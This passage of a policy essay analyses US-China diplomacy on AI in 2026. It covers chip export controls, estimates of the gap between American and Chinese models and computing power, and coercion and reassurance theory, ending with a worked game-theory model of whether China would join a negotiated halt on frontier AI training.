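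Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises to work on AI *anquan* might mean preventing an AI from escaping its developers or protecting the state from hackers. Yuyuantantian probably overstated the difference between the two countries when it claimed that the Americans worry about AI devastating human society, whereas the Chinese worry about specific risks in everyday use. The same article proposed that the two governments agree on what counts as a serious loss of control and tell each other quickly when a model escapes. Xie (2026), in *中国AI威胁论*, cites three editions of a Chinese AI safety framework, the latest from September 2026, as evidence that China has never avoided the subject. Xie works at a think tank under the foreign ministry and was arguing against further technology restrictions, which the essay says would "deepen mutual distrust",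 so it presents the official case more than it tests it.

China's demand for equal access might be harder to meet under a halt. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would free chip sales, giving China much of what it has asked for. But China could hardly describe itself as an equal if it also had to stop trying to make better chips of its own.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi and President Biden had agreed to the idea in San Francisco. American participants have said that the Chinese delegates complained about the chip controls. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary at the time supports their account. It reported an exchange of views on the risks of AI and the role of the United Nations, and said that China had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. CCTV News' later retrospective,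 *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), mentioned only the talks on technical risks and global governance. The two countries had just agreed to a new dialogue, so CCTV had less reason to bring up the earlier protest.

The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, though he and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next event in CCTV's chronology is President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. CCTV reported that Trump and Xi agreed there to hold government talks on AI, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it. That summer, former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US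 security interests* (Chow, 2026). This is a sensible argument to make to sceptical Americans, but it could also make Chinese officials warier of the talks.

On 30 August, three weeks before the talks, Yuyuantantian published the two conditions mentioned in the previous section. Washington would have to prove that the rules binding American companies cover safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" discussion. Yuyuantantian also said the line between genuine threats and mere competition "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties", Bloomberg reported.

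The demand for a joint line between security threats and ordinary competition would, if met, give Chinese officials a say in whether the chip controls are legitimate. Washington calls the controls a security measure, while Beijing calls them an attempt to hold back a competitor. A joint line would also matter for a halt. Supporters of a halt regard training ever more capable models as a threat, whoever does it, but most companies and officials in both countries see training a better model than a rival's as ordinary competition.

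The talks went ahead in New York on 20 September, although China's foreign ministry had rebuked Anthropic's Dario Amodei that month for urging curbs on China's AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). A foreign ministry official had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it in New York, where he had come to discuss trade with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials who negotiate over tariffs and rare earths were now handling AI. That gave the subject a higher rank but also made it easier for either side to trade concessions on AI for something unrelated.

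Very little about the AI discussion was made public. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers it in one sentence, which confirms that it took place. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side later told Yuyuantantian that time had been very short, and that the two delegations had mostly set out their attitudes and concerns and left specific problems for November. That may explain how the talks could happen so soon after the conditions of 30 August, because the Americans had nothing to prove first if the talks weren't "substantive".

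Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit "produced no major breakthroughs", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CCTV called the channel an important breakthrough and reported that the presidents had established a regular AI dialogue, with the next round scheduled for November.

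Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a channel doesn't require strategic trust between the two countries, because by setting it up they only acknowledge that they share certain weaknesses. It could help each government find out quickly whether a cyberattack by an AI system was deliberate. But it only works if the other side answers, and in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

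The hardest test of the new arrangement came in November. BIS published the remote-access rule on a Monday, and both Chinese ministries condemned it the next day. Xi still met Trump for an hour in Shenzhen that Thursday. Ng reported that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport the day before, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

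In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. He also said that China had ordered few H200s and that "the remote access has been curtailed" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He saw no conflict between the agreement on military AI and competition between the two countries.

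The talks therefore survived a new round of controls, which is evidence against the view that any tightening will make Beijing quit them. It is weaker evidence that the controls do no harm. Xi had other reasons to be welcoming that week: he was hosting Asia-Pacific leaders, the trade truce was due to expire in January, and he expected to see Trump again in Miami in December. MOFCOM's threat of countermeasures also still stood. Beijing may be deliberately keeping AI safety separate from the chip dispute, or it may simply have wanted a good summit.

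It is also unclear whether the two governments have ever discussed limiting AI development. These public accounts mention only incident reports, keeping AI away from terrorists, and human involvement in military decisions. Yuyuantantian calls the first two "low-hanging fruit", and all three would leave both countries free to train whatever they like. A government gives up nothing by discussing such measures, so it can keep talking while its rival restricts its chips. A halt would limit what both countries could train, and Beijing has already objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, according to Lim and Kok.

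Some Chinese commentators think it is unrealistic to ask China and the United States to stop competing over advanced chips and frontier models. Zhang (2026) made this argument in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, published by the financial news outlet Yicai on 1 November, and proposed a system for "managing competition" instead, with strict limits on sensitive technology and more cooperation on safety testing and crisis communication. Zhang does not speak for the government, but the arrangements that Xi and Trump made in 2026 fit this description fairly well.

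## How far do the controls hold China back, and will that last?

The controls give Washington leverage only to the extent that they hold China back. In 2026 the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American ones. China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and was making a much smaller share of the new supply. So far, China's chip shortage is much more severe than the visible lag in its models.

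### The gap between the models

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chris McGuire put the gap at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, gives no source for the figure, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached the same one that spring. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of problems) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI 2026).

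CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. It used a method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. In this method, a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, so it succeeds half the time when the two are equal.

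DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. Most of the difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper that it trailed by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

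Independent estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this comparison would miss a better model that a Chinese company kept to itself. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes those figures and adds that the gap was somewhat wider on long, complicated attacks.

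How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on who does the testing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The American and British institutes then jointly tested its hacking ability, using a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the strongest American models gained full control of the target about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did.

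Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that, according to Stanford's AI Index, the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. But such percentages depend heavily on the method. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) got anything from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent using different measures. Percentages also make the weaker model look closer than it is, because two models near the top of an easy test get nearly the same score. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

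McGuire also claims that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, but shows no calculation. Epoch AI has not recorded a lead that large since 2023, a period in which Washington repeatedly tightened the controls. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months and blamed both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

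None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the controls. Chinese developers might trail anyway, since the six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But training on the output of American models may have helped them catch up in ways that chip controls can't prevent. The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from DeepSeek. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that the company has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The controls probably account for some of the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how many months.

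### How much computing power China has

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same rated speed. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the supply of chips to estimate China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from demand and reached the same number. The analyst calculated that Chinese AI companies would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for their work, then assumed that they use only 20 per cent of their capacity. The agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because a different guess about idle chips would have given a very different total. Companies worldwide had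 sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

China's chips are also more scattered. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

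Besides training models, developers need chips to serve customers, run experiments and operate AI agents, so two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of work out of them. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up the development of the next models. If so, a shortage of chips will hold China back more in future than it has so far.

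### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the main Chinese company that can manufacture them. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and roughly a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process in mass production fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

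Memory is the tightest limit for now. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs cut into chips) a month by the end of 2026, and that Huawei's baseline plan would need at most 20,000. But Chinese companies have only begun to make HBM in quantity. They had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its stock in 2026.

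Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, which suits some stages of running a model but not others. The rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

McGuire also estimates that China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, which is probably a little low. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, a ratio of just under 4 per cent, or 6 per cent at the top of the range. McGuire's comparison covers all American firms, including Google and Amazon, which also design AI chips. But for 880,000 to be 2 per cent, the American total would have to be 44 million, nearly twice Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's count also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. An estimate of 2 to 4 per cent would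 be safer, though the difference hardly matters for policy.

McGuire's earlier forecasts are a reason for some caution about Huawei's limits. In December 2025 his central assumption was that Huawei would make 400,000 chips that year. He presented 800,000, double the highest public estimate, as a very aggressive scenario, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. Huawei used largely foreign parts, so its output doesn't prove that Chinese suppliers can do the same, but forecasters have underestimated how many chips Huawei could assemble.

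### Legal ways around the shortage

China has far more computing power than its own factories could have supplied. Perhaps a third of it was smuggled, but Chinese companies have also had several legal ways to get it.

Until November 2026, the simplest way around the controls was to rent chips. About 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent commercially worldwide, and renting could have added more than 60 per cent to the computing power inside China. The remote-access rule targets these rentals. A Chinese company can still rent below the threshold of about 760 H200s. With that many chips, it could train a model with 10^24 operations in less than six weeks, but a run of 10^26 operations would take about ten years. So if BIS enforces the rule, it will prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for frontier training but not for smaller projects. But BIS could approve enough licences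 to undo much of the effect.

The rule's section on chip factories addresses a different gap. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processors for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. The tighter presumption about advanced designs should make that harder to repeat.

Licensed sales could matter more than renting, but so far they haven't. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's actual sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, equivalent to about 80,000 chips at the 2025 price of an H100. Sales have been low partly because Beijing put its own conditions and limits on imports to protect its push for self-reliance, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

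Better algorithms are the one substitute for chips that export rules can't restrict. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint, because developers such as DeepSeek get more out of each one through better memory management and synthetic data. This is partly right. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But American companies can adopt the same techniques, especially when Chinese developers publish them, and apply them to many more chips. Efficiency lets China reach a given level of ability sooner, but doesn't by itself close the gap with the United States.

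China can also compensate with electricity. It has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, two and a half times the American total, and added 370 in 2024, according to *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026). Huawei can therefore link thousands of weak, power-hungry chips into one system. It plans to ship systems with up to 8,192 chips. Systems that large depend heavily on good software because data often has to cross slow, shared connections.

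### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls say the handicap won't last because the controls are building up Nvidia's Chinese competitors. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its money pays for Huawei's next chip. Brookings makes a version of this argument, but it also relied on the belief that AI progress had stalled, which the rest of 2026 disproved. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, cites Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole Chinese supply chain as evidence that the controls can't stop China from keeping pace.

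This may matter most for software. Nvidia's programs for running AI on its chips are far better than Huawei's, partly because leading developers have spent years finding faults in them. Epoch AI describes a possible "flywheel" in which the controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, developers find the problems, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive. There are signs of this happening. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power, at least on paper, because H20 sales had paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether that is technically plausible as an open question.

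Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China had been producing chips for years before the AI boom. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which had a third of the H100's speed at a third of the price, came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Huawei must have designed it before that October's controls. This is good evidence that the ambition came before those controls, but it doesn't prove that Beijing would have had it without US restrictions, because the first Trump administration had already begun to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

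Both sides could be right about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win from Nvidia, while a ban on selling lithography machines or memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The argument that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is therefore a reasonable objection to chip bans but a weak one to equipment restrictions, at least in the next few years. The MIRI treaty would let chips be sold freely but allow a veto over machine sales, so it might slow Chinese chipmaking more than the present controls do, and Chinese negotiators would notice this.

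Washington's policy changes help test the two accounts. If the controls drive self-sufficiency, Chinese developers should order fewer Huawei chips and work less on Huawei's software whenever they can legally buy from Nvidia. If Beijing drives it, Chinese officials should restrict imports of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows their sale. The evidence so far partly supports both accounts. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's hardware when they can get it, which suggests that bans send business to Huawei. But Beijing has limited imports of the H200, so Huawei would have had some protection from competition even without an American ban. McGuire thinks China refused the H20 to negotiate for better chips. That explanation was plausible in 2025, but it fits less well with China's small orders after Washington approved the H200.

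Researchers could also check whether SMIC and the memory maker CXMT built factories faster after the controls than they had planned beforehand. Another useful comparison would be between AI chips and older-generation chips, which Beijing also wants to make at home but Washington has mostly not restricted. If Chinese output of the older chips had grown as fast, the controls would probably explain little of Huawei's rise.

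### When the handicap will be greatest

If Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, down from nearly 4 per cent in 2026. The fall would come from losing foreign memory, as output based on Chinese HBM would rise over the same period from about half a per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

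After 2028 the forecast depends on how fast Chinese memory production grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Nvidia's output should also grow between those years, since the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5 times a year. But that growth needs electricity, and one forecast is that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028. A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it learns to build its own advanced lithography machines while American companies run out of power. Epoch AI also doesn't expect China to build such machines before 2030.

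China's chip shortage will therefore probably be worst in 2027 and 2028, after the stockpiles run out and before Chinese memory makers can replace them. Its effect on models could come somewhat later, because companies train today's models on chips they already have. The gap between US and Chinese models is much harder to forecast. It narrowed on several measures up to the summer of 2026, and the November rule is too recent to have changed it.

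This suggests that an offer of chips in exchange for a halt will be worth more to China in the next two years than it is now, and less in the 2030s. But Chinese officials can make the same calculation and may prefer to wait. Meanwhile, China's total computing power will keep growing even if its share of the world's falls. If Huawei's chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's, the Horinger data centre could already complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks and reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 in nine hours.

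## When does pressure produce an agreement, and when does it harden a rival?

Chinese officials could respond to the chip shortage by accepting a halt in exchange for chips, or by spending more on Huawei and waiting. Political scientists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly in disputes over territory and weapons, and have identified some conditions under which pressure makes a rival give way and others under which it makes it more determined.

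### Threats need promises

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop a rival from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make it act or change course. To deter, a state can prepare its defences and wait. To compel, it usually has to begin the punishment, keep it up until the rival gives way and set a deadline. It also has to explain how much is enough, because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far, as "stop where you are" does. Persuading China to stop training frontier models would be compellence, because Chinese companies are already training them.

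Every such threat contains a promise. A guard who says "One more step and I shoot" is also telling the intruder that standing still is safe. If the guard is going to shoot anyway, the intruder has no reason to stop. In compellence the promise is harder to believe, because the rival must trust that a punishment already under way will end and that its first concession won't lead to a second demand. Schelling warns that starting a campaign of pressure also tempts a government to change its aims halfway through. His *The Diplomacy of Violence* adds that the victim may need to hear what the other side does not want. In a negotiation over a halt, American officials might have to convince China that they don't want to keep it behind permanently.

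One of Schelling's examples resembles an export control. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against American wishes, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left. The threat worked, and Schelling thinks such pressure is fairly safe because it builds slowly and never quite provokes a violent response. But the French only had to leave one valley, and everyone could see whether they had gone. China would have to comply with a halt for years. When compliance takes that long, Schelling writes, the threatening state needs a pledge, a hostage or a form of pressure it can resume. Washington could stop chip sales again if China cheated, although it couldn't recall chips already sold.

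### The assurance dilemma

Powerful states are surprisingly bad at using threats to make other states change their behaviour. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) cites three counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 per cent of the time. Threats against nuclear weapons programmes have succeeded more often, in 15 of 21 attempts, but Pauly counts any concession as a success, even a temporary one.

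Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, blames many of the failures on targets' belief that they will be punished whether or not they comply. Governments pay little attention to this problem. American national security strategies since 1987 contain, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances. Steps that make a threat more believable can also make targets doubt that complying will spare them, a trade-off Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma". A state strong enough to punish a rival easily, for example, can also easily keep punishing it after it complies.

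Pauly makes the argument in words, but some simple algebra shows how a stronger threat can backfire. Suppose the target expects punishment with probability *d* if it defies the threat and probability *c* if it complies. The punishment would cost it *P* and the concession *K*. It should comply only if

(*d* − *c*) × *P* > *K*.

Raising *d* from 0.6 to 0.9 helps if *c* stays at 0.1, because the difference grows from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the same measures raise *c* to 0.5, the difference shrinks to 0.4, and the threat becomes less effective even though it is more credible. A harsher punishment can make up for this, and Pauly agrees that targets will risk more to avoid severe pain. But if *c* is as high as *d*, no punishment will produce a concession, however severe it is.

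Even a sincere government may keep punishing a rival that has met one of its demands, because it has tied the same punishment to several. Pauly recommends giving each demand a separate penalty. The chip controls fall far short of this, since Washington has used them to weaken China's armed forces, preserve a technological lead and bargain for rare earths. A halt would not settle all of those matters.

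A punishment can also continue because of "spoilers", allies or domestic politicians who want more from the target than the negotiators do. In 2017, for example, Congress restricted the president's power to lift some sanctions on Russia. Negotiators therefore have to show that they can control the spoilers or keep them out of the decision.

A third danger is that the concession will reveal something incriminating. If a Chinese baseline declaration listed smuggled chips, for instance, Washington might respond with new penalties. Pauly suggests that the threatening government first disclose what it already knows, so that the target can admit that much without making things worse.

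Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of a government's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. According to Pauly, their survey experiments found that a history of breaking bargains can make later assurances less believable. Washington's reversals over the H20 would therefore hurt it in a negotiation over a halt, even if it put its promises in writing.

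Pauly distinguishes coercive assurance ("I won't punish you if you comply") from reassurance ("I mean you no harm"). A halt would need both. Even if Beijing believed that the controls would end, it could still doubt that American companies would stop training.

### Deterrence or a spiral?

Whether a rival needs firmness or reassurance depends on what it wants. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two models of how conflicts begin. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state takes concessions as a sign of weakness and demands more. The standard example, according to the political science website Good Authority, is Munich in 1938, where Neville Chamberlain hoped that a compromise over the Sudetenland would satisfy Hitler. In the spiral model, a state takes precautions for its own safety, its rival mistakes them for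 aggression and responds in kind, and each response seems to confirm the other side's fears. The standard example is the First World War.

According to a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government adopts a policy in the false hope that it will make the rival comply. The handout adds that pressure often works where concessions would make things worse, and vice versa. For a halt, the equivalent errors would be lifting the controls when the Chinese government planned to cheat, or tightening them when it would have agreed to stop.

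A spiral can begin even if neither side wants a conflict. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that without an international authority to enforce agreements, even states satisfied with the status quo struggle to reach goals they know they share. In one of the spirals described in Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals*, a state knows that its precautions threaten others but takes them anyway for its own security. Similarly, an American official could accept that the chip controls alarm Beijing and still consider them necessary.

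Asked which model is right, Jervis answered that "it depends", chiefly on what the rival wants. Hostile behaviour is poor evidence of that, because frightened states and greedy ones both build weapons and make threats. Better evidence comes from situations in which the two would act differently. A state that only wants security should pass up easy chances to expand, prefer defensive weapons and answer a concession with one of its own. An aggressor would be more likely to accept the concession and ask for another. If Washington eased the chip controls, it could see whether China offered limits on training in return or trained larger models. However, a patient aggressor might behave well until it had more to gain.

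Better understanding won't always help, either. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) points out that states can go to war even when they see each other accurately. According to notes on the article at adambrown.info, for example, the Second World War would still have happened without the misperceptions of the 1930s, because Britain and France would have fought Hitler sooner. If either government intended to exploit a halt, the other would be right to refuse it.

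### Small concessions and costly signals

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse a spiral, called "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction" or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step and takes it without waiting for a deal. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains. A government can try this without knowing which of Jervis's models applies, since a small step does little harm if the rival exploits it. But an aggressor can also reciprocate a small step by giving up little, in the hope of exploiting a larger one later.

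The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. "Trust" here means the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) turned Kydd's model into a laboratory game with two rounds. In the second round, "benign" players earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated, 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing for cooperating alone. "Hostile" players instead earned 67 cents if both cooperated and $1 for exploiting a partner, so they earned more by not cooperating, whatever their partner did. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Players knew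 how likely their partner was to be benign, and saw their partner's first-round choice before playing the second round.

Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a partner is benign. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents times the factor, but can gain an extra 67 cents by exploiting a trusting partner in the second. That chance comes up one time in three, so it is worth about 22 cents on average, and pretending to be benign loses money on average once the factor is above two-thirds. If the factor is too high, benign players won't risk cooperating either, and in the model nobody cooperates when it reaches 2. In between, only benign players cooperate, so players can tell from the first round whom to trust.

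A joint statement about AI safety is probably weak evidence that a government would keep to a halt, because one that intended to cheat would happily sign it too. Stopping all frontier training unilaterally would sacrifice too much. A government might credibly signal its intent, without giving up too much, by letting foreign inspectors into a few data centres or openly slowing its own companies for a few months.

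The experiment partly supported the theory. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game repeatedly. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but much less often than the model predicted. Kydd had argued that benign states could always find a suitable signal, however little they trusted each other at first. In the experiment, however, pairs of benign players who started with low trust failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Results from students playing for a dollar may not apply to heads of government. But the students knew the rules, the payoffs and the odds, while American and Chinese negotiators would have to guess at most of these.

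How people respond to reassurance may also depend on what they already believe. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals polarised opinion. A generous Chinese offer on AI might likewise persuade Americans who already favoured a deal and leave the hawks unmoved.

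Rewarding cooperation can make it harder to tell why a rival is cooperating. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between getting cooperation now and building trust for later. If the United States offered chips in exchange for Chinese restraint, even a government that planned to cheat would have a reason to show restraint for a while. Washington might get the behaviour it wanted but learn little about China's intentions.

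### A worked example

A simplified, one-round version of Kydd's model shows how chip controls could prevent a halt that both countries want. Suppose China must choose between halting and racing without knowing which the United States will choose. Using invented numbers, China's payoff is 4 if both halt, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it halts alone.

If the United States halts with probability *p*, China's average payoff is 4*p* from halting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Halting is therefore at least as good for China as racing when *p* is 2/3 or more.

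Suppose next that the United States is either cooperative and will halt, or predatory and will race. Chinese officials initially think there is a 75% chance that it is cooperative. That is high enough for China to halt, since halting gives it an average payoff of 3, compared with 2.75 from racing.

Then Washington imposes chip controls. Chinese officials think that a cooperative United States would do this half the time, for ordinary security reasons, and a predatory one 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, their belief that the United States is cooperative becomes

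(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.375 / 0.6 = 0.625.

This is below 2/3, so China races, even if the United States is in fact cooperative and would have halted. Chinese officials make this choice because they have reasoned correctly from ambiguous evidence, not out of anger.

If both types of government imposed controls equally often, China's belief that Washington is cooperative would stay at 0.75 and the halt would go ahead. In this model, trust falls only because a predatory government is more likely to impose controls than a cooperative one. For the same reason, China's belief would have risen to about 0.94 if Washington had been free to impose controls and had not done so.

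Verification would reduce the amount of trust that a halt requires. If inspectors could warn China of American cheating early enough for it to resume training before it fell far behind, halting alone would be less disastrous. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1.5, halting gives China 1.5 + 2.5*p* on average, and the belief it needs falls from 2/3 to 1/3. China's belief is still 0.625, so it now halts despite the controls.

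Washington has tightened the controls several times. The table shows how China's belief would fall if each round were separate, equally strong evidence.

| Rounds of controls | Belief that the US is cooperative | Halt without verification? | Halt with verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.625 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.48 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.34 | No | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 0.22 | No | No |

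The table probably exaggerates the damage. A government that has imposed controls once is likely to tighten them again whatever its motives, so later rounds are weaker evidence of those motives than the first. But the table does show that verification of a given quality can make up for only a limited amount of distrust.

The controls could also encourage a halt by making racing less attractive. Suppose they reduce China's payoff by 0.5 whenever it races, but end as soon as it halts. Without verification, racing now gives China 1.5 + *p*, and the belief it needs falls from 2/3 to 1/2. China would then halt with a belief of 0.625, because the pressure outweighs the loss of trust. But if the controls would continue after a halt, China would lose 0.5 whatever it did, and the belief it needs would return to 2/3. As Schelling argued, punishment that continues regardless gives the target no reason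 to comply. The promise to end the controls need not be fully credible, since with these numbers a one-in-four chance that they would end is just enough.

### What the example leaves out

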